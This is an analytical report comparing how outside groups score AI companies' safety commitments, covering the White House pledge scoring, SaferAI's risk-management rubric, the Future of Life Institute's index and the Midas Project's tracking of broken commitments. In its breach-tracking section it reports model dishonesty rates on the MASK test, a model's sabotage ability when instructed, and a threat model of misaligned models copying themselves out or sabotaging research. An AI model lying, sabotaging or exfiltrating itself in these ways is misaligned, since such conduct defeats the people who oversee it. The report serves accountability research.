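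The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers gave every member two points about sharing information for belonging to the Forum. Those points account for less than seven of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

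### From a sentence to a score

The indicator on access to model weights shows how a written commitment can be scored. In the pledge, companies agreed to protect unreleased weights, including by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues turned this into a two-part test. The company must restrict access to staff who need it for their role, and the restriction must apply specifically to weights. Limits on access to data or code don't count.

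OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Cohere had stated that only employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it failed because the researchers held that securing cloud infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. Inflection also failed, because it had mentioned only data and code. The researchers found nothing for Adobe.

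Other results are harder to defend. Google passed because it limits access to necessary personnel, but the recorded reason doesn't mention weights. On a neighboring indicator, the researchers wrote that Google gave no information about weight security for its Gemini models. Anthropic failed because its Responsible Scaling Policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically tying them to weights. Yet Anthropic had earned the point on that neighboring indicator partly for two-party controls, which are meant to protect the weights by requiring a second person's involvement. A different pair of scorers could easily have swapped the two results. The researchers published a reason for each of the 480 scores, so outsiders can find such cases.

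Palantir also got the point, along with the other two for weight security, because the researchers didn't consider it a developer of frontier models and gave it a yes by default. This explains an inconsistency in the paper. The introduction gives the industry average for weight security as 17 percent and lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero. In the full table, the three default points give Palantir 100 percent and raise the average to 23 percent.

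The same kind of default had a larger effect on the commitment to mark AI-made content, where the average score was 92 percent. Eight of the sixteen companies had flagship models that didn't generate audio or images, and the researchers gave each of them all four points, as many as Apple earned on the whole list. Leaving those questions out for the companies they didn't fit lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent and nearly eliminates Anthropic's lead over Google.

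Stability AI received no such allowance. It got three zeros for weight security even though it releases model weights openly, and a rule about which employees may handle the weights means little once a model is out. The researchers thought it was a mistake to ask the same things of companies with such different businesses, and recommended that future pledges say which companies each promise is for. A fixed list is fair because it applies the same questions to every company, but some of those questions won't fit all sixteen companies when they are as different as Palantir and Stability AI.

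### What a zero can mean

A score of one means the researchers found public documents sufficient to show that the company had done what it promised. A score of zero means only that they didn't find such documents, which can happen for several reasons.

A company may miss a point because it did not do what the item describes. It may also have done it and said nothing, which is quite likely for security. A firm with a program to catch employees who might steal model weights has good reason not to describe how it works, and only Anthropic got that point on evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and some may have lacked the authority to reveal what they had shared with governments or other firms. Finally, the search may have missed published evidence, since companies take documents down or bury them several layers deep in their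 websites.

The recorded reasons sometimes narrow down these explanations. The reason given for Adobe's zero on access to weights is "No relevant evidence found", which fits all of them. Cohere's zero came from a sentence that the researchers read and judged insufficient. The two zeros look identical in a table of scores. So the low average for weight security is good evidence that companies said little about it in 2024, but weak evidence that they left their weights unprotected.

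Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies only on what they disclose. They think this is fair because the companies made these promises in public and many had spoken in favor of transparency. It also lets each company raise its own score by publishing more. They accept that full openness about security could help attackers, but reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could say more without giving much away. This argument is less convincing for the program against insider threats, where only Anthropic and Palantir received the point, and Palantir received it by default.

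### Why yes or no

The researchers scored every indicator as one or zero to break vague commitments into questions narrow enough to answer, which they expected would leave less room for the scorer's opinion. Scorers also find it easier to apply one clear threshold than several vague ones. The researchers acknowledge that this loses information, but point out that anyone can combine the yes-or-no answers into a finer scale or use the published evidence to score the companies differently.

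An earlier project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence allowed a middle score. Fifteen researchers scored companies from zero to two on how clearly their policies matched 42 practices the British government had recommended. A middle score would have suited Cohere, which had disclosed something close to what was needed, but it would also have given scorers two boundaries between scores to disagree about instead of one.

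There is a test of whether yes-or-no scoring kept opinion out. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items independently, and they agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. Where they differed, the whole team discussed the item and settled on a score. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is generous. When only two answers are possible, scorers agree often by luck. If each of them said yes about 53 percent of the time, as the final scores do, they would agree on half the items by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that could occur beyond chance:

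(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of one would mean perfect agreement and zero would mean no better than luck. Statisticians usually call a value near 0.5 moderate.

The 117 disagreements come to an average of about seven per company, out of thirty indicators. Many would cancel out in a company's total, and discussion presumably corrected some plain errors. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are only one point apart, so a single disputed indicator could change the order of the top three. The disagreements would not close the wide gap between OpenAI and Apple.

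Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording. The companies had promised to "protect children", for example, without saying from what or how. The researchers therefore gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against the goal. Meta got the point for its partnerships with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

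The standard also varied between companies on clearer questions. For reporting a model's limitations, Google got the point for a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI did not get it, because its system card described safety problems but did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively. On the range of risks that a company's red-teaming covers, Amazon and Meta lost the point because they hadn't shown tests for self-replication or for the effects of tool use. The recorded reason for giving Anthropic the point mentions neither, though its documents may well have covered both.

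Some of this unevenness probably arose because the researchers worked out the detailed pass criteria during the scoring, when they found that they disagreed. They had fixed only the questions in advance. That is a sensible way to build a first version, but a second round with the finished criteria and new scorers would measure rater agreement more fairly.

Even when every answer is settled, the ranking depends on how the answers are added up. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than twice as much as protecting model weights, with three. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, Microsoft would pass Google for third place, with 74 percent to Google's 72. The White House never said which commitments mattered most, and neither method is obviously right.

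### Letting companies answer

Companies know things about their own practice that a search can't find, so an obvious way to resolve doubtful zeros is to ask them. Wang and colleagues don't describe letting companies reply to draft scores. They did read what eight of the companies had published about keeping the commitments, and disputed some of it. Meta claimed to have kept the promise to share information by releasing documents about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public information. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but didn't say whether they covered its AI systems.

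The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2023 edition inspired the White House study's method, gives companies a larger role. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models for the December 2025 edition, and the index's team wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic. Submitting a report did not guarantee a high score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares the six companies scored in all three editions. Anthropic was among the top two, while Meta and OpenAI, which submitted their own reports, were the bottom two.

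## The case for graded ratings

A yes-or-no check gives weak and strong provisions the same mark. METR marked eleven of twelve companies, including Amazon and xAI, as having measures to protect their model weights. Amazon's framework covers the subject in nearly three pages and names the encryption standards the company uses. xAI writes only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the French nonprofit SaferAI gave Amazon 74 percent for these measures and xAI zero. Supporters of graded ratings argue that readers need to know about such gaps, so reviewers have to judge how strong each provision is as well as whether it exists.

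Weighing a governance provision takes more judgement than finding it. SaferAI tries to constrain that judgement with a detailed published rubric, while the Future of Life Institute gives the evidence to a panel of experts and lets them decide what matters most.

### SaferAI's rubric

SaferAI's researchers applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies, which meant making 780 separate judgements. They took the criteria from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, who adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, or dimensions:

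- Risk identification covers how a company works out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds at which it must add safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

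Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within each dimension, SaferAI weighted the criteria by how important it thought each was for managing risk.

The researchers chose from seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. A zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, 50 means a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100 means the highest possible standard. The researchers made the steps smaller near the bottom to separate companies that say nothing from those that say a little. On this scale, xAI's sentence about information security arguably deserved a 10 on at least one of the relevant criteria.

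For every judgement, SaferAI published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words and cover a little over 100 pages of frameworks.

### One criterion, worked through

A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether the company has set a tolerance, at least in words, for every type of danger it covers. For example, a company could name an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario it would not allow.

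Meta lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each type of danger, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. SaferAI gave Meta 75 percent, the highest mark on this criterion. xAI got 50 percent. It had set a numerical limit for misuse, at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term. A presence check would have given at least two of these three companies the same result.

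The criterion belongs to a small group about setting a risk tolerance, on which Meta scored only 22 percent overall. A complete tolerance combines severity with probability, such as less than a one percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. Meta scored 10 percent on that criterion because it had only expressed a hope that sharing its approach would encourage better ways of quantifying risk. The other criteria in the group cover whether the company sought outside advice on its tolerance and whether it justified any departure from industry norms. Almost every company scored zero on both.

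To combine the marks, SaferAI multiplies each one by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a group had just two criteria, with weights of 1 and 3. A company with marks of 75 on the first and 10 on the second would get (1 × 75 + 3 × 10) / 4, or about 26 percent. Its score would be much closer to 10 than to 75 because the weaker answer has three times the weight.

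Meta scored 23 percent for risk identification, an average of 27 percent across risk analysis and evaluation, 20 percent for risk treatment and 15 percent for risk governance. The four dimensions count equally, so its overall score is their average, which rounds to 21 percent.

### What the word "may" costs

SaferAI gives lower marks for "we may" than for "we will". It argues that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, which they can't do if the company hasn't settled on a plan. Under some criteria, a company can partly make up for a loosely worded promise by having an outside auditor check what it does.

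Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, so SaferAI could compare their marks before and after the changes. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, xAI wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement, and it dropped its commitment to outside testing of safeguards. SaferAI lowered xAI's marks for outside verification, emergency procedures and information sharing.

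Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It had promised that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, "will be updated" through further testing, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It also removed a number from one of its thresholds. It had defined a dangerous acceleration of AI research as, for example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, but now refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". SaferAI lists the criteria on which each company lost marks but doesn't say how many points it deducted for each change.

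The penalty for "may" is also uneven. Google DeepMind's weakened sentence still earned 75 percent, the best mark of the twelve, on whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards work. Four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, shared the top mark of 50 percent on another criterion, the commitment to stop development if safeguards fall short. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" at its highest capability threshold, while xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI lost marks for not covering the withdrawal of models already in use, but the identical score does not reflect the difference in wording that SaferAI set out to capture. METR had marked xAI as having no commitment to halt development.

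California's law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and marking down vague wording is a useful way to offset it. A company can have good reasons to write "may", since nobody knows which safeguards will work against future models. SaferAI accepts this, and also that a company can weaken a document without changing what its staff do.

### The results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
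|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
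| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median score is 18 percent. SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that it calls aspirational, so a low score doesn't mean what it would on an exam. SaferAI is comparing an industry that has written safety frameworks for about three years with industries that learned from decades of accidents. Anthropic's score of 34 percent means that its document is a long way from what SaferAI would expect of a nuclear operator, not that Anthropic failed a test that other AI companies could pass.

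The individual marks are often more informative than the totals. All twelve companies got zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. None got more than 10 percent for setting a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through. Some companies near the bottom of the table did very well on particular points. Naver got 90 percent for saying how often it would test its models (every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold). Cohere, which came last overall, got the highest mark for explaining how it decides which risks to deal with first.

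Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on how the dimensions are weighted. OpenAI did better on identifying and analyzing risks, while Anthropic did slightly better on treating them and much better on governance, where it earned credit for naming an executive responsible for its policy. If governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. SaferAI's discussion of the results also gives OpenAI's governance score as 39 percent instead of 35, perhaps left over from an earlier round of scoring, and the higher figure would tie the two companies. The gap between either company and Cohere is too wide for the weights or this discrepancy to matter.

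The scores are also becoming outdated. SaferAI released ratings on the 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported, and revised them as companies changed their frameworks. The table reflects version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (May 2025), the August 2025 version of xAI's framework, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy ranked first, but Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so the paper's percentages are no longer current.

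### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated a score, which it calls the peer ceiling, for an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had published on each subject. It took the highest mark earned on each of the 65 criteria and combined those marks using the usual weights. On governance, the imaginary company would have Anthropic's responsible executive, G42's risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group and Microsoft's internal audit.

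SaferAI puts the ceiling at 51 percent in its results and conclusion, but at 54 percent in its abstract and executive summary. The discrepancy comes from risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is 28 percent in one set of figures and 39 in the other. The ceilings for the other dimensions are 47, 54 and 75 percent in both, so the two averages are:

(47 + 28 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 51

(47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 ≈ 54

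The higher figure is more likely to be right. OpenAI alone scored 28 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, so the ceiling could be that low only if OpenAI had the best mark on every criterion in the dimension. But G42 got 90 percent for describing how secure its model weights must be at each level of capability, while OpenAI got 10 percent. With either figure, the ceiling is roughly three times the median.

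The ceiling is good evidence against a company's claim that nobody could publish a particular commitment, because another company already has. It is weaker evidence about what companies can do in practice. SaferAI can't tell from the documents whether the company with the best text follows it, or whether a practice that suits one developer would suit another. No company has tried to adopt all of the best provisions together, and some of them might need the same staff and money.

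On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI regards as the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Those five might be able to learn from the companies that got the top marks. But SaferAI also points out that a company with less capable models is under less pressure to carry out its commitments, so it can publish ambitious ones more easily. It is easy to promise to pause development, for example, if the company doesn't expect to build a model that would trigger the pause.

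Taking the highest of the twelve marks probably pushes the ceiling up a little, because scorers are sometimes too generous and the highest mark tends to be one of the generous ones. Scorers are also sometimes too harsh, so averaging the twelve marks tends to cancel out the errors.

### What SaferAI doesn't score

SaferAI scores whether a company describes a process and how fully, but not how good the process is. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would never reach them before release. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. SaferAI says it would need internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work to catch either problem.

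A mark is better understood as a judgement of how detailed and firm the company's description is, because the scorers have seen only that description. The definitions of the marks can give a different impression, since a mark of 90 percent means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature".

Before SaferAI limited its ratings to frameworks, it drew on everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers, for its first ratings in 2024. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* presented an early version of the ratings, scored out of five, and reported that every company fell well short of the "strong" grade above four.

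SaferAI narrowed the scope to frameworks partly because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic published work in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers nobody has specified in advance. If Anthropic's framework doesn't mention this practice, a reader can't tell whether the company still does it. SaferAI also wanted to avoid rewarding large companies for publishing more, and it found that model cards varied too much in depth, even within one company, to compare consistently.

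These reasons are sound, but the choice means that a company with excellent internal practices and a framework with little detail will score badly. SaferAI answers that it picked practices companies ought to describe in public, so a low score still reflects a shortcoming in the document. The choice also helps explain why Meta scores a point above Google DeepMind in this table but well below it in broader ratings.

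Nobody outside SaferAI can tell how much the scores depend on who assigned them. One researcher scored the criteria in three dimensions and a colleague scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the marks, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This probably made the marks more consistent, but it produced no measure of rater agreement like the one Wang and colleagues reported. Raters using a seven-mark scale can disagree at any of its six boundaries. Readers can at least check any single mark against the published quotation and reasoning.

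### Seven experts and no fixed weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than documents. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain covers safety frameworks. Others cover the tests a company ran on its current models, the harm its products have caused, its protection of whistleblowers and its plans for AI that exceeds human abilities.

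The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company publications, news reports and outside benchmarks. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters that are hard to see from outside, such as how it uses new models internally before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't. It was the first time xAI had not replied since the Index began.

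Seven experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each expert graded only the domains in their area of expertise, and they could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall result.

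| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
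| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded |

The winter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In early December 2026, the summer edition was still the newest edition listed on the institute's home page.

Letter grades make some small differences look large. The Future of Life Institute uses the American scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- is worth 2.7. It evidently rounds down, so Anthropic's 2.66 becomes a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B- and lift xAI from an F to a D-. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.28 in summer 2026, a drop of 0.03 points that took it from a C+ to a C. The text of the summer report gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but the report's tables and the account in Axios give it a C.

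OpenAI's lower grade is therefore almost no evidence that its conduct got worse. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use, and Trager joined the panel. Either change could move an average by 0.03. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to explain this way.

Some of the 37 indicators measure a company's attitude more than its safety practice. One of the ten on information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could do neither and still run careful tests.

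### A published rubric or expert judgement

Meta's framework shows what expert judgement can add. SaferAI gave Meta its top mark for risk modeling, which means setting out how a model could lead to a disaster. The Index's reviewers also praised Meta's modeling, but they judged its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and one stressed that these were "a severe threat vector". An expert can let one serious gap outweigh a dozen well-written paragraphs, while a scorer with a fixed list can do so only if somebody gave that gap a heavy weight in advance.

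Experts can also respond to developments that a rubric's designers didn't foresee. In 2026 the panel criticized several companies for making their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause unilaterally "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- between the two editions.

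The grade and the criticism could both be reasonable. Anthropic's framework might have improved in other ways, and reviewers praised its detailed definitions, its thresholds and its plans for outside reviews. But the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the critic gave a good grade despite the criticism or a low one that the rest of the panel outweighed. Nor can they tell how far apart the seven experts were, since an average of C could come from general agreement or from a mixture of As and Fs.

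The panel also had no common rule for missing evidence. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. For safety frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- although neither has published one, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D. SaferAI avoids this problem by scoring only companies with a framework, but its table therefore omits the others.

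SaferAI is more useful to a company that wants to know why it lost marks, because it can point to the sentence at fault and suggest a better one. Readers who want a rough overall view of a company, including its record as well as its documents, will learn more from the Index. The institute could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously, which would show how much the reviewers disagree while still protecting them from pressure.

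### Ties between the raters and the companies

SaferAI discloses in footnotes to its paper that it helped G42 write its safety framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and received the highest or joint-highest mark for its risk committee, outside audits and security requirements.

The marks may be fair. G42 does promise yearly external audits, for example, and a framework written with help from risk management specialists is likely to contain what they look for. But SaferAI was partly grading its own work, and it then used G42's provisions to raise the peer ceiling, its main evidence of what other companies could achieve. It could have asked outsiders to score G42, or published the ceiling with and without G42. The criteria are also SaferAI's own, since Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray worked on both the paper that supplied them and the paper that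 applied them.

The four indicators in the Index's safety frameworks domain are SaferAI's four dimensions, and SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence it had gathered on each company. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and left all the grading to them. The reviewers also had more recent evidence, so they were not simply repeating SaferAI's scores.

Even so, the two ratings are not independent, because the reviewers behind one of them worked from notes by SaferAI's researchers. If those researchers missed or misread a passage, the reviewers could easily make the same mistake. Both ratings put Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if two groups had each read the documents from scratch.

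## The case for tracking broken commitments

In August 2025, xAI set a numerical limit in its safety framework on how often its models could lie in a particular test. About a week later, it released a model that lied far more often than the limit allowed. A checklist or rating would have given xAI credit for setting the limit, and even a careful reader of the framework would have missed the breach. Supporters of breach tracking conclude that a commitment matters only when someone checks whether the company kept it.

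### The Watchtower

The Midas Project, the nonprofit that graded the Seoul signatories, records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them on a dashboard named the Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project's own publication, sorts the main cases by how the company treated its rule. It accuses xAI of ignoring a rule, and OpenAI and Google of evading theirs. It classes Anthropic as changing its rules, because the company dropped its pledge to pause development and wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy California's law.

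A company that weakens a promise before acting has not broken it, so a count of violations has to leave such changes out. Deciding whether a company ignored a rule or evaded it also takes judgement, because it depends on whether the company's reading of the rule is plausible.

The Midas Project, a campaigning group funded by donations, makes that judgement itself. It says that when it finds backtracking, it presses publicly for a correction, "mobilizing employees, customers, and civil-society allies". It has gathered more than 10,000 signatures on an open letter to OpenAI about the company's restructuring. Its entries are best read as one side's accusations, and Gallagher acknowledges that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a model ships. But much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, so readers can check the accusations.

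### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating is for models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company wasn't certain the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out after the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

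In Fortune's (2026) summary, OpenAI had promised not to release a High model without first putting safeguards in place. OpenAI did introduce safeguards against people misusing the model, including automated monitoring and identity checks for heavy users of the model's hacking abilities. The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model running inside OpenAI might, for example, try to copy itself to outside computers or sabotage research.

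The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated both its framework and SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the framework requires these safeguards only when a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI said this model had not shown such autonomy.

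OpenAI had given the same interpretation in a system card note, where it conceded that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who had both criticized the 2025 revision of the framework, came to the same conclusion.

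An outside summary written before the dispute partly supports both sides. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, listed what a High cybersecurity rating would trigger. The list included misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use and didn't mention autonomy, which supports the critics. But the item on safeguards ended with the word "probably", so at least one attentive reader had found the framework's text unclear.

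Even on its own interpretation, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, and on the judgement of its own experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work, but Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

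OpenAI's account suggests more clearly that adequate misalignment safeguards were not in place. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", but it thought the monitoring suggested a low tendency toward misalignment. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, also found low rates of deceptive behavior, though the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to attempt it.

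The case therefore depends mostly on what the framework required. If OpenAI's note only clarified the framework's original meaning, the company may have followed its rules. If the note narrowed the requirement, OpenAI changed a rule in the same document that announced the first model to trigger it. In that case, a court might not accept a note deep in a system card as the published new version that SB 53 requires for a material change.

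No court has had to decide whether OpenAI complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 against OpenAI or any other developer. The lack of public action is weak evidence of whether OpenAI complied, because an investigation could be under way or the office could have decided that the wording was too unclear to win a case.

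### Google's Deep Think update

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

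This comparison probably overstates the effect of the update, since extra reasoning time alone can raise a score. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Still, the Midas Project had good reason to ask whether Google had evaluated the update. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, includes a card for the older Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none dated 12 February 2026.

A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

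A week later, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) supports this inference by describing the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation, but a trade press article can't establish which model was running on Google's servers.

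The evidence of a breach is weaker here than in OpenAI's case. The quoted commitment is to carry out evaluations, not to publish them. If Google ran suitable tests before the launch, it met the commitment, though outsiders can't see what it tested or when. Whether the updated Deep Think was a new model matters more under California's law, which requires a transparency report before or alongside a new model. If it was, Google's report may have been a week late.

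### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's first draft framework contained a promise that anyone with a calendar could check. In February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to publish an updated version "within three months". Dataconomy (2025) reported in May that the company had missed its deadline, and the full framework came out on 20 August.

In that document, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a model having "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying and records its answer, then asks it in a separate conversation, without the pressure, what it believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

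xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, gives the new coding model a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns", because it had built the model for programming and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Yet earlier in the same card, xAI explained that it had run its usual safety tests because people could use the model for general chat.

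The framework's limit applied to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models. Gallagher also argues that loss of control is a greater risk with coding agents, which act on a user's computer, than with chatbots. xAI called the limit its criterion for deployment, so it can hardly expect readers to treat it as optional, though its best defense is the "may utilize" wording that METR quoted. This is the clearest breach of the three, since xAI published both the limit and the result that exceeded it. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, so the breach had no consequences under that law.

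The Midas Project made a mistake about what happened next. Gallagher writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking, from November 2025, had an "honesty rate" of 49 percent. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) the figure is a dishonesty rate of 0.49, so the model met the limit, as Gallagher also says, but only just. With 1,000 questions, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in a result) is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

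or 1.6 percentage points. The model was one point under the limit, so another 1,000 questions of the same kind could easily have put it over.

xAI broke the limit once but left it in place for several more months. It appears in the framework that xAI (2025) updated on 30 December to comply with SB 53, two days before companies became legally bound to follow their frameworks. The next April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a much lower dishonesty rate of 0.27. But xAI had used "a modified version" of MASK and didn't explain the modifications, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

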